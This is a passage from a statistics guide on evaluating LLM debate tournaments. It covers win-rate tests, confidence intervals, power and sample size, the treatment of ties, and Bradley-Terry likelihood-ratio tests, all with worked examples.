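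Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) are more critical of normal intervals in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. They simulated small evaluations with known success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and checked how often each type of 95% interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some normal intervals extended past 100% and some had zero width, which always happens when a model gets everything right.

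This result and that of Fagerland and colleagues, who found that the uncorrected normal test never exceeded a false positive rate of 5.4%, seem to conflict because the two teams used different standard errors. The z formula above uses the standard error for a fair coin, 0.5/√n. Bowyer and colleagues criticised the common practice of estimating the standard error from the data as √(w(1 - w)/n), where w is the observed win rate. This estimate is too small when w is far from 50%. For 8 wins in 10, it gives z = 2.37 and p = 0.018, whereas the exact p-value is 0.109. With 10 trials, a test that uses this estimate has a false positive rate of 10.9%.

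With 100 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the error rate is 5.7%, only modestly above the nominal 5%. Much of the shortfall that Bowyer and colleagues measured must therefore come from success rates near 0 or 1. Their warning applies most to short or lopsided matchups.

### An interval for the win rate

The p-value of 0.081 for A against B doesn't show that the two are equal, and a confidence interval shows how far apart they might be.

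The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the win rates that an exact test with 2.5% in each tail would not reject. Its lower limit is the win rate at which 26 or more wins would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 26 or fewer would. For A against B, the interval runs from 48.3% to 79.4%, so A might be slightly worse than B or might beat B about four times out of five.

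The Wilson interval does the same with the normal test, using the standard error that each candidate win rate implies:

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n - k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For k = 26 and n = 40 this is (27.92 ± 6.22) / 43.84, or 49.5% to 77.9%. The recipe that Bowyer and colleagues criticised gives 50.2% to 79.8%, the only one of the three intervals that excludes 50%, so a researcher who used it would conclude that A beats B.

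In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Wilson intervals contained the true win rate close to the nominal 95% of the time, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every win rate as equally likely. For A against B, the Bayesian interval is 49.4% to 77.9%, almost the same as Wilson's. The Bayesian calculation also gives a 97.0% probability that A's true win rate is above 50%. The remaining 3.0% is exactly half the mid-p value of 0.060. This relationship holds whenever A leads, which supports using mid-p if one finds it reasonable to start by treating every win rate as equally likely.

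The confidence interval should match the test. If A wins 60 of 100 trials, the exact p-value is 0.057, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 50.2% to 69.1% and excludes 50%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, 49.7% to 69.7%, includes 50% and always agrees with the exact test when the null hypothesis is a 50% win rate. Researchers who prefer Wilson's narrower interval should expect it to conflict with the test occasionally and say in advance which one they will rely on.

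Confidence intervals are most useful when the win rate is close to 50%. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the language model Llama 3.1 405B held 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, with five raters judging each debate. The model's win rate was 51.2%. If all 500 judgments were independent, the Wilson interval would be 47% to 56%. If the five raters of a debate always agreed, there would be only 100 independent results, and the interval would be 42% to 61%. The correct width is presumably somewhere between these two. Both intervals are consistent with Belluzzo and colleagues' description of the model as "competitive", but calling it "equal to the humans" would claim too much.

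### How many trials a matchup needs

With 40 decisive trials, A needs at least 27 wins for a significant result. A reaches that threshold 44% of the time if its true win rate is 65%, and 21% of the time if it is 60%. Because 27 wins in 40 is 67.5%, every significant result in A's favour overstates A's win rate by at least 7.5 points if the true rate is 60%.

Researchers usually plan for 80% power. The normal approximation gives the number of trials in two steps. A result is significant in A's favour if the observed win rate is above 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n. For A to clear that line 80% of the time, A's true win rate p must lie above it by 0.84 of its own standard errors, √(p(1 - p)/n). Solving for n gives

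n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 - p))) / (p - 0.5))²

For p = 0.6, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39, the denominator is 0.1, and n is 194. For p = 0.56, the denominator falls to 0.06 and n rises to 543. Halving the lead, p − 0.5, roughly quadruples the number of trials.

The exact test needs slightly more trials, because its actual false positive rate is below the level allowed. With 194 trials, its power against a 60% win rate is about 76%. Power first reaches 80% at 199 trials, then falls to 79% at 200 because significance then requires one more win. It is sensible to plan for a few per cent more trials and ignore these small dips.

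Off-the-shelf sample-size calculators can overstate the number of trials a matchup needs. Most compare two independent groups, and they give about 388 trials per group for rates of 60% and 50%, but a matchup is a single group compared with a fixed 50%. It is also easy to underestimate the sample size. Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and tools give half the required number of questions when users adjust their output for paired data in the obvious way.

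*SFT-TA* (2025), which tests language models on sorting qualitative data into themes, sets a threshold for win rates in advance. It uses a one-sided exact test on 100 paired comparisons, estimates that the smallest win rate the test would detect with 95% power is about 70%, and accepts only win rates above that as reliable gains. For a single uncorrected test, the exact calculation gives a figure closer to 66%, so the threshold is somewhat strict.

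Power should be calculated before the debates, because calculating it afterwards from the observed win rate only restates the p-value. In any experiment, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a calculated power of about 50%. *PEAR* (2026), which tests a method for improving models' answers through debate, reports this kind of after-the-fact power for eight comparisons. The comparison with the lowest power, 0.586, also has the highest p-value, 0.044. *PEAR* treats this as a sign of consistency, but the match is almost inevitable because both numbers are calculated from the same result.

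Kotawala uses the observed gap more carefully, to calculate how many questions a benchmark would need to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. That requires z to reach 2.80 (1.96 + 0.84), so a benchmark on which the gap only just reaches significance has about half the questions it needs. By this standard, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, were too small for the benchmark to detect.

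*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding synthetic data to get more power from few trials. Its test rejects the null hypothesis if the real data alone are significant at, say, 5%, or if they are significant at a looser level, such as 7%, and the real and synthetic data together are significant at 5%. The false positive rate can't exceed the looser level, however bad the synthetic data are. But the benefit can disappear because wins come in whole numbers. In a one-sided exact test with 40 decisive trials, 26 wins give p = 0.040 and 25 give 0.077, so the cut-off is 26 at both levels and the synthetic data can't change the result. With 100 trials, the looser level lowers the cut-off only from 59 to 58.

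These sample sizes count only decisive trials. If a share t of the questions end in ties, a researcher needs n / (1 - t) questions to get n decisive trials.

| True decisive win rate | Decisive trials | Questions if 25% tie | Questions if 50% tie | Questions if 80% tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,044 | 1,566 | 3,915 |
| 56% | 543 | 724 | 1,086 | 2,715 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 | 388 | 970 |
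| 65% | 85 | 114 | 170 | 425 |
| 70% | 47 | 63 | 94 | 235 |

The figures in the last column are plausible. Carro and colleagues ran 145 questions in each of six matchups, or 870 trials per debate format. Of these, 358 (41%) were decisive in the sequential format and 185 (21%) in the simultaneous format. At those rates, reaching 194 decisive trials in one matchup would take about 470 questions in the sequential format and more than 900 in the simultaneous one. The average simultaneous matchup had 31 decisive trials, which gives 80% power only if the stronger debater wins about 76% of them.

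## Removing ties: what it tests and what it hides

The exact binomial test uses only decisive trials, which can be a small minority in a debate tournament. Whether a researcher loses anything by dropping the ties depends on how the ties arose and what the test is meant to show.

### Draws and splits

Some ties are draws the judge declares when its instructions allow them. The number of ties depends heavily on how the researcher asks for a verdict. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares two ways of judging the same 7,000 pairs of responses. When the judge model scored each response separately, 59.8% of pairs tied, partly because it used only about 20 different scores. When it was asked to pick the better response, 3.9% tied.

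How often human judges declare a tie depends just as much on the question. For *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) collected 100 debates from an online debate site, along with its users' votes. Only 7 debates were tied overall, but 67 were tied on the use of sources. When Liang and colleagues had models score the same debates, they counted a gap of up to three points on sources as a tie, to match how people ignore small differences.

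Other ties are splits, in which the judge chooses the same answer before and after a side swap and so gives each debater one win. An order swap can also produce a split, if the judge picks the first text both times or the second text both times. A judge that splits may still be confident in both choices. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models choose the more relevant of two texts in both orders. In about 75% of the resulting ties, the model made opposite choices with confidence above 0.95 each time.

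A judge tossing fair coins would split its two verdicts on a question half the time, because two of the four possible pairs are splits. With four verdicts per question, it would tie 2–2 on 37.5% of questions (6/16), whereas 79% of trials tied in the simultaneous debates of Carro and colleagues. Model judges also differ from coins when they reread the same material. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judge models compared pairs of chatbot answers ten times each and gave the same verdict all ten times on 76% to 93% of items, compared with the 0.2% expected from coin tosses.

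### The same calculation as McNemar's test

Suppose A and B debate each of 145 yes-or-no questions twice, swapping sides for the second debate. A wins both debates on 42 questions, B wins both on 17, and they split the other 86. The table sorts the questions by the answer the judge chose in each debate.

| | B defends yes, judge picks yes | B defends yes, judge picks no |
|---|---|---|
| **A defends yes, judge picks yes** | 50 (split) | 42 (A wins twice) |
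| **A defends yes, judge picks no** | 17 (B wins twice) | 36 (split) |

The judge picked yes on 92 questions when A defended yes and on 67 when B did. McNemar's test checks whether those two totals differ by more than chance. The null hypothesis is that the judge's answer doesn't depend on who defends yes. The exact version uses only the two cells where the judge's answers differ, 42 and 17, so it is the same as the exact binomial test on the 59 decisive trials (p = 0.0015).

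The two split cells are called concordant because the judge's answers agree. The 50 questions in the upper left count towards both totals (92 = 50 + 42 and 67 = 50 + 17), so they cancel when we subtract. If the concordant cells held 80 and 6 questions instead of 50 and 36, the totals would be 122 and 97, and the difference would still be 25. Swapping the names A and B also leaves every split a split. A split therefore can't favour either debater, but it does show that the choice of debater didn't change the answer on that question.

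Dropping splits can also remove the judge's preference for an answer from the estimate of A's lead. Suppose A's odds of beating B before a neutral judge are s to 1. The judge's preference multiplies the odds of whoever defends the favoured answer by b, and the two verdicts are otherwise independent. A's odds are then s × b when defending the favoured answer and s/b when defending the other. A double win for A is therefore (s × b) × (s/b) = s² times as likely as a double win for B. The preference b cancels, even if it varies from question to question. Fagerland and colleagues similarly note that a model that gives every subject its own probabilities leads to the same McNemar test statistic.

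In the example, s² is 42/17 = 2.47, so s is 1.57, and A would win about 61% of debates before a neutral judge. The decisive win rate is higher, at 71%, because a decisive trial requires two wins on the same question, which squares the odds. It therefore overstates A's chance of winning a single debate.

All of this requires the debaters to actually swap sides between the two debates. In the sequential debates of Carro and colleagues, the debaters took turns choosing a side, and the opponent argued the other. If A preferred yes and B preferred no, A argued yes in both debates. Two wins for A may then only mean that the judge favored yes, and a split means that the judge's verdict changed even though the sides did not.

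### Half-wins and their variance

An alternative to dropping ties is to count each one as half a win. A then has 42 + 43 = 85 wins out of 145, or 59%, which is easy to interpret because it is A's share of the 290 individual verdicts. But treating 85 out of 145 as an ordinary binomial count gives a p-value of about 0.04 (0.046 from the exact test, 0.038 from the normal approximation), roughly 30 times the 0.0015 from the decisive trials.

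The naive test overstates the variance. A win or a loss differs from the expected score of 0.5 by half a point, so each decisive trial adds 0.25 to the variance. A tie scores exactly 0.5 and adds nothing. With 59 decisive trials, the variance of A's total under the null hypothesis is 59 × 0.25 = 14.75, and its standard deviation is 3.8. The binomial formula counts all 145 trials as decisive, which gives a variance of 145 × 0.25 = 36.25 and a standard deviation of 6.0. A's total is 12.5 above the expected 72.5, which is 3.3 standard deviations with the correct variance and 2.1 with the binomial one.

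Counting ties as half-wins gives the same test as dropping them, provided the variance is correct. A's total exceeds its expected value by (wins - losses)/2, and its standard deviation is √(wins + losses)/2. Their ratio is (wins - losses)/√(wins + losses), the normal statistic from the previous section, which doesn't depend on the number of ties. Using the wrong variance for half-wins also makes a Bradley-Terry test of a whole tournament reject too rarely.

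*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered comparison of model judges, avoids the problem by scoring ties as 0.5 and calculating the standard error directly from the scores. A's standard error is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.2 under the binomial formula, and the 95% interval for its score is 54% to 64%.

### The argument over zeros in the sign test

Statisticians have argued about removing ties since the 1940s in connection with the sign test, which compares the numbers of positive and negative differences in paired data. A difference of zero is equivalent to a tie.

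Dixon and Mood (1946) proposed counting half the ties as positive and half as negative, as in the naive test above. By 1951 Dixon had co-written a textbook that advised leaving them out. Hemelrijk (1952), in *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present*, proved that leaving them out gives the more powerful test, and noted that for a given ratio of positive to negative differences the advantage grows with the share of ties. In the example with 86 ties, A needs at least 38 wins to 21 losses for significance at the 0.05 level if the ties are dropped, and at least 42 to 17 if they are split. If A's true decisive win rate is 65%, the test has a power of about 60% when the ties are dropped and about 20% when they are split.

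A third option is to toss a coin for each tie and award the whole trial to one debater. This restores the binomial variance, so the test is valid, but the restored variance is only noise from the coin tosses. Putter showed in *The Treatment of Ties in Some Nonparametric Tests* (1955) that randomising reduces the power of the one-sided sign test in both small and large samples. If a researcher tossed coins for the 86 ties in the example, the result would be significant 54% of the time.

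Putter proposed the normal statistic instead. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, concluded that in large samples no other test has more power against any one-sided alternative. Irle and Klosener (1980), in *Note on the Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, corrected this by showing that for certain hypotheses no test is best against every alternative. Coakley and Heise (1996) compared many versions of the sign test and recommended Putter's for two-sided problems. They had also proposed a version that weighted each tie by two thirds, but in later work with Wittkowski they found it biased. Changing the weight to one half turns it back into Putter's test.

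Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010), in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties*, still thought that dropping ties wasted information. Their test uses the distribution of wins minus losses over all trials, with the tie probability set to the observed share of ties. With ten trials and a one-sided 5% level, it rejects the null hypothesis after 4 wins, no losses and 6 ties, and after 6 wins, 1 loss and 3 ties. The exact test rejects it in neither case (p = 0.0625 both times), but the mid-p version, which also ignores ties, rejects it in both (p = 0.031 and 0.035). So a researcher could get the extra power in these two cases without using the ties. Bian and colleagues also claim much higher power in large samples, which is hard to accept because their large-sample statistic is identical to Putter's. Under their null hypothesis, the variance of wins minus losses is the number of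 trials times the share that are decisive, which equals wins plus losses when the observed share is used.

A more serious objection to dropping ties concerns the hypothesis being tested. Course notes from the University of Minnesota, which call the practice "honest cheating", take a data set with 21 positive differences out of 25 (p = 0.00046) and add a million zeros. Dropping the zeros leaves the p-value unchanged, although the treatment now makes a difference in only 25 of the 1,000,025 cases.

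Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019), in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*, trace the disagreement to two different research questions. They recommend discarding the zeros when the question is whether increases are more common than decreases, and keeping them as evidence for no change when the question is what typically happens. In their example, patients took a drug, and heart rate rose in 15, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 2. Discarding the zeros gives p = 0.0075. Their test of the typical (median) response, which keeps them, gives p = 0.022, and would give p = 0.57 with 12 unchanged patients instead of 2.

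Removing ties is the right way to test whether A is more persuasive than B, because that question is about which debater wins more often. Whether it usually matters which of them argues the case depends on the typical result, which in the example is a tie. A won outright on only 29% of questions, so a test of whether either debater wins more than half of all questions would be far from significant. In these data, A is more persuasive and the choice of debater usually makes no difference, but a paper that reports only p = 0.0015 leaves out the second finding.

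### Models with a tie probability

Another approach is to model the ties. The Bradley-Terry model gives A and B strengths π_A and π_B and sets A's chance of winning to π_A/(π_A + π_B) and B's to the remainder, so a tie has probability zero. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) each added one parameter, ν, that controls how often ties occur.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind both. Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge cannot perceive differences below some threshold and calls them ties. A's chance of winning is then π_A/(π_A + νπ_B), where ν is at least 1. Davidson started from an axiom of choice theory, that the ratio of A's wins to B's wins should equal the ratio of their strengths. The Rao-Kupper model violates it. Davidson also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric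 mean of the two chances of winning. Together these requirements give

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

and B's chance has π_B in the numerator. Equally strong debaters tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and ν = 0 gives back the Bradley-Terry model. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, points out that a change in ν leaves the ratio of wins to losses untouched.

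The estimated strengths depend on the model. For 42 wins, 17 losses and 86 ties, Davidson's model puts A's strength at 2.5 times B's, while the Rao-Kupper model puts it at 1.75 times. The models also treat ties differently. The Rao-Kupper model attributes them to differences too small for the judge to perceive, which is a natural explanation for a declared draw but a poor one for a split, where the judge may have been confident in both conflicting verdicts.

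Davidson's model suits splits surprisingly well. Under the earlier assumptions about s and b, the chances of a double win for A, a double win for B and a split are in the proportions s², 1 and s(b + 1/b). These are Davidson's formulas with π_A/π_B = s² and ν = b + 1/b. A judge with no preference has b = 1 and ν = 2, which means that equal debaters split half the time, as with coins. In the example ν is 86/√(42 × 17) = 3.2. That many splits would come from a judge who, faced with equal debaters, picked a favourite answer 74% of the time. (This assumes that the preference is equally strong on every question, which is unlikely.)

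In a single matchup, the tie parameter ν in Davidson's model can fit any number of ties, so only wins and losses provide evidence about strength. A likelihood-ratio test of equal strengths therefore gives the same result with or without the ties. If several matchups share one ν, ties provide a little information, because under the model they are more likely between close opponents. For example, if equal debaters tie 35% of the time, debaters 100 Elo points apart should tie 34% of the time, and debaters 200 points apart 32%.

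Sharing one ν may also be unrealistic. Glickman examined 19,453 chess games between players rated within 200 points of each other and found that draws became more common as the players' average rating rose. Glickman's model therefore lets the tie probability depend on average strength. Ties could also be more common between strong debaters if they neutralise each other's arguments and leave the judge with its initial preference.

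*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' replies. Earlier rankings of these votes counted each tie as half a win. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls this a heuristic and uses Davidson's model instead. Ameli and colleagues found that with a single tie parameter, both models' errors on ties exceeded 10%. They then gave each chatbot a few tie parameters and computed each pair's tie parameter from those of its two members. This reduced the error on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a comparable amount. A separate parameter for every pair would risk overfitting, since 100 chatbots form 4,950 pairs.

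A debate tournament with four debaters has only six matchups, so a researcher can fit a separate tie parameter for each. Ties then do not affect the strengths estimated by Davidson's model, and it ranks the debaters in the same order as a Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the decisive trials. When it is unclear whether to include a tie parameter, *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several judges, sets aside 20% of the verdicts and keeps the parameter only if it helps to predict them.

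### Do ties mean that the debaters are equal?

Rating systems that count a draw as half a win pull the two ratings together, as if a draw were evidence of equal skill. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of arena votes (106,000, 30,000 and 24,000 comparisons), in which 30% to 40% of the results were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates after draws improved prediction accuracy by 1% to 3% in relative terms, even though draws were still among the results to be predicted. With a Bradley-Terry system on one data set, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

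Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the users' queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only among the 10% of comparisons with the largest gaps. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws come more from the query than from equal ability. The evidence about easy queries supports this, but the weak effect of the rating gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson's model also predicts only a slight fall in draws over a gap of 200 points.

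Arena draws differ from debate ties in two ways. They are all declared draws, and they often occur because both chatbots answered an easy query well, whereas debaters defend opposite answers and cannot both be right. Still, one-sided questions should also produce ties in debate. If one answer is much easier to defend, or the judge already believes it, whoever defends it wins, so each debater wins once when they swap sides and the question is a split. Debate ties therefore seem likely to depend on the question at least as much as arena draws do. The gain in prediction is harder to apply to debate, because it was small and concerns ratings updated vote by vote.

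If every matchup in a tournament uses the same questions, researchers can check whether ties come from the questions or from evenly matched debaters. Ties that come from the questions will recur on the same questions across matchups, while ties between evenly matched debaters will be concentrated in the closest matchups.

### What to report

A decisive win rate or a score can mislead when reported without the number of ties. Here is the earlier record alongside that of another pair, C and D, on the same number of questions.

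| | A against B | C against D |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 42 | 80 |
| Losses | 17 | 40 |
| Ties | 86 | 25 |
| Decisive win rate | 71% | 67% |
| Score | 59% | 64% |

A has the better decisive win rate and C the better score. The two are linked by

score = 0.5 + (1 - tie rate) × (decisive win rate - 0.5)

so a large lead among a few decisive trials and a smaller lead among many can produce similar scores. The decisive win rates also rest on different selections of questions, since each matchup drops the ones it tied on. That makes it risky to compare them across matchups.

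A reader can calculate both rates and redo the test from the three counts. Researchers should also count declared draws separately from splits and state how many verdicts make up a trial, because both affect how many ties to expect by chance. A full report of the example would read: "A won 42 questions, lost 17 and split 86, with two verdicts per question and no declared draws. A's decisive win rate was 71% (95% Wilson interval 59% to 81%, exact p = 0.0015) and its score was 59% (54% to 64%)."

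## Testing all debaters at once with the Bradley-Terry model

In the example tournament, A leads B 26 to 14, A leads C 30 to 10 and B leads C 24 to 16. Only A's lead over C is significant on its own. A researcher may still want to know whether the three debaters differ at all. The Bradley-Terry model combines all 120 decisive trials in a single test of that question.

### One strength per debater

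The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, with chess players in mind. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it took their names. It gives each debater a strength s, and only the difference between two strengths affects who wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(s_A - s_B))

A difference of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. If we write π for e^s, the formula becomes π_A / (π_A + π_B), the form used in the previous section.

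Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, A's odds against C must be 6 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty derivations, one of which starts from this multiplication rule alone. They also describe the main rival, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one and usually fits almost identically. The choice of curve therefore matters little. The much stronger assumption is that one number per debater is enough to predict every matchup.

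### Fitting the strengths

The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the observed results, treated as a function of the strengths. Writing p_AB for A's chance of beating B, the likelihood for the example is

L = p_AB^26 (1 - p_AB)^14 × p_AC^30 (1 - p_AC)^10 × p_BC^24 (1 - p_BC)^16

The best-fitting strengths maximize L. Setting the derivatives of log L to zero shows that, at the maximum, each debater's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For A, this means 40 × p_AB + 40 × p_AC = 56. The fit therefore depends only on each debater's total wins and the number of trials each pair held.

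Adding the same amount to every strength leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so the strengths need a constraint to make their values unique. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the geometric mean of the π values to 1, which makes π a competitor's odds of beating an average opponent. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Bradley-Terry model* makes the π values sum to 1 instead. Both constraints give the same win probabilities and the same test.

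The equations have no general closed-form solution, but Zermelo also supplied a method for solving them. Start with every π at 1 and repeatedly replace each one by

new π_A = A's total wins / (n_AB / (π_A + π_B) + n_AC / (π_A + π_C))

where n_AB is the number of decisive trials between A and B. In the example, the first round gives 1.40, 0.95 and 0.65. Further rounds, rescaled to a geometric mean of 1, settle at 1.77, 0.93 and 0.61.

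| Matchup | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate | Strength difference | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 65.5% | 0.643 | 112 |
| A against C | 75% | 74.5% | 1.070 | 186 |
| B against C | 60% | 60.5% | 0.428 | 74 |

Newman rearranged Zermelo's formula into one that reaches the same answer faster. On simulated data with 1,000 players, Newman's version took 12 iterations on average, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) studies the family of methods that includes both. With four debaters, any of them finishes instantly. Ordinary logistic regression software can also fit the model. Each decisive trial becomes a row with +1 in one debater's column and -1 in the other's, the outcome records whether the +1 debater won, and the regression has no intercept.

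### From strengths to Elo points

Elo ratings use the same curve with different units. A strength difference of 1 equals 400 / ln 10 (about 174) Elo points. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, multiply each strength by this number and add 1,500, which doesn't change any prediction.

Henniger and Poesia (2026) instead fix one of the 18 language models in *The Token Games* at 1,000 points, choosing it by alphabetical order. That model's confidence interval has zero width because its rating can't vary. The other models' intervals describe the uncertainty in the difference between their ratings and that model's, so they would change with a different reference model.

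The traditional Elo method updates the ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *am-ELO* that each update uses one result to take a small step towards higher likelihood, and that such steps rarely settle at the maximum. A likelihood-ratio test needs the maximum likelihood, so the ratings must be fitted to all the results together.

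Elo differences also depend on how the researcher handles ties. Suppose each matchup in the example had 60 ties on top of its 40 decisive trials. If we count ties as half-wins, A scores 56 out of 100 against B, and A's lead shrinks from 112 Elo points to 42. Leaving ties out can make the lead larger than it would be for a single debate. If a debater had to win twice on the same question for a trial to be decisive, then under the previous section's assumptions, the odds of winning a decisive trial are the square of the odds of winning a single debate, which doubles the Elo difference. A lead of 112 points would then correspond to 56 points in a single debate before a neutral judge.

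The distances depend on the judge too. Kargi and Salinas rated 55 chatbots using eight judge models. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with those from human votes, but the ratings were off by 28 to 63 points on average. The judges tended to rate strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Under the coin-flip null, all strengths are equal and every fitted probability is 50%. The log-likelihood of the example is then 120 × ln 0.5 = -83.18. With separate strengths it rises to -75.32. The test statistic is twice the gain:

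2 × (-75.32 + 83.18) = 15.7

A model with separate strengths always fits the data at least as well as one with equal strengths, even when the debaters are equal, so we compare the statistic with the distribution it would have by chance if they were equal. For large samples this is the chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of squares in the sum is called the degrees of freedom.

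For A against B alone, the doubled gain is 3.66, which is close to the square of the normal statistic z from the earlier section, 3.60. The two nearly match because the log-likelihood is approximately a parabola around its peak. With k debaters, the doubled gain behaves like a sum of k - 1 such squares.

The test has k - 1 degrees of freedom because only differences between strengths matter. A's lead over B and B's lead over C determine A's lead over C, so three debaters have only two free differences. The null hypothesis has none, since it sets every difference to zero. The test in the example therefore has 2 degrees of freedom, and a test of four debaters has 3, even though there are six matchups.

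With 2 degrees of freedom, the p-value is e^(-statistic/2), which in the example is e^-7.86, or about 0.0004. At the usual 0.05 level, the cut-off for the statistic is 5.99 with three debaters and 7.81 with four.

Samuel Wilks proved the general chi-square result in 1938 for models with a fixed number of parameters, which suits a tournament with a few debaters and many trials. On large leaderboards, however, the number of strengths grows with the data. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions*, proved that the test of equal strengths remains valid in this setting under certain conditions. When many competitors are being compared, the statistic is approximately normal, with a mean near the number of competitors compared and a variance of twice that number.

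There is a shortcut that needs no fitting. Mehra (1964), in *Rank Tests for Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Several Treatments*, names two tests of equality then available for win-or-lose comparisons, the Bradley-Terry likelihood-ratio test and one by James Durbin. For pairs, Durbin's test measures how widely the win totals are spread. If every matchup has n decisive trials, its statistic is

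4 × (sum of squared differences between actual and expected wins) / (n × k)

The expected total for each debater in the example is 40 wins, and the actual totals are 16 above, 2 below and 14 below. The squared differences add up to 456, so the statistic is 4 × 456 / 120 = 15.2. The same chi-square distribution gives p = 0.0005.

### Why pooling gives a smaller p-value

If we fit each matchup separately, the doubled gains are 3.66 for A against B, 10.46 for A against C and 1.61 for B against C, for a total of 15.73. The Bradley-Terry model captures all but 0.02 of this total with two free strength differences instead of three separate win rates. Testing the three win rates without the model would require 3 degrees of freedom and give p = 0.0013. The Bradley-Terry test gives a smaller p-value partly because it assumes that one strength per debater is enough.

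About two thirds of the total comes from A's 30 to 10 lead over C, so the pooled result isn't new evidence for B's lead over C. But pooling can also reveal a difference when no single matchup does. Suppose A leads B 25 to 15, B leads C 25 to 15 and A leads C 26 to 14. The exact p-values are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.08, yet the Bradley-Terry test gives about 0.02. The pooled p-value is lower because chance rarely produces three such leads that agree on the same order, though it could easily produce any one of them.

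### Few trials

The chi-square distribution is an approximation that can fail in small tournaments. With three debaters and two decisive trials per matchup, there are 2^6 = 64 equally likely sets of results under the null. The most extreme are perfect orderings, in which one debater wins all four of its trials and another loses all four. Their statistic is 2 × 6 × ln 2 = 8.3, which gives a chi-square p-value of 0.016. But there are six such orderings, one for each way of ranking three debaters, so the true p-value is 6/64, or 0.094.

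At the 0.05 level, the test's false positive rate in this design is therefore 9.4%. With one trial per matchup the rate is zero, because no result is extreme enough to reject the null hypothesis. It is 8.2% with three trials and 5.1% with four, so the approximation improves quickly. Unlike the binomial test for a single matchup, this test can exceed its nominal rate.

The shortcut based on win totals gives p = 0.069 for a perfect ordering in the two-trial design, much closer to the true 0.094. Butler (1997), in *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression*, simulated 10,000 tournaments for each of many designs and found that the chi-square approximation for this statistic was good even for very small designs. The relevant size of a debate tournament is its number of decisive trials, which may be small even when there are many questions.

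### Perfect records and disconnected tournaments

If A had won all 80 of its trials, the likelihood would keep rising as A's strength increased, so A's best-fitting strength would be infinite. Software often stops at some large number and reports it as a rating, but that number depends mainly on the program's stopping rule.

The likelihood-ratio test still works, because the log-likelihood approaches a finite limit even though the strength doesn't. A's trials would contribute 2 × 80 × ln 2 = 111 to the statistic. Wald tests, which divide a strength by its standard error, can fail to find anything unusual about a debater that never lost, because the standard error also becomes enormous. Even in less extreme simulations, Yan and colleagues found that likelihood-ratio tests had substantially more power than Wald-type tests.

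Lester Ford gave the general condition for finite strengths in 1957. However we divide the debaters into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. If one group won every trial between them, the estimated gap between the groups is infinite. If there were no trials between them, we can't estimate the gap from the data. The data can lack such trials when a researcher combines two separate tournaments, or when every trial between two groups ends in a tie and the analysis drops the ties.

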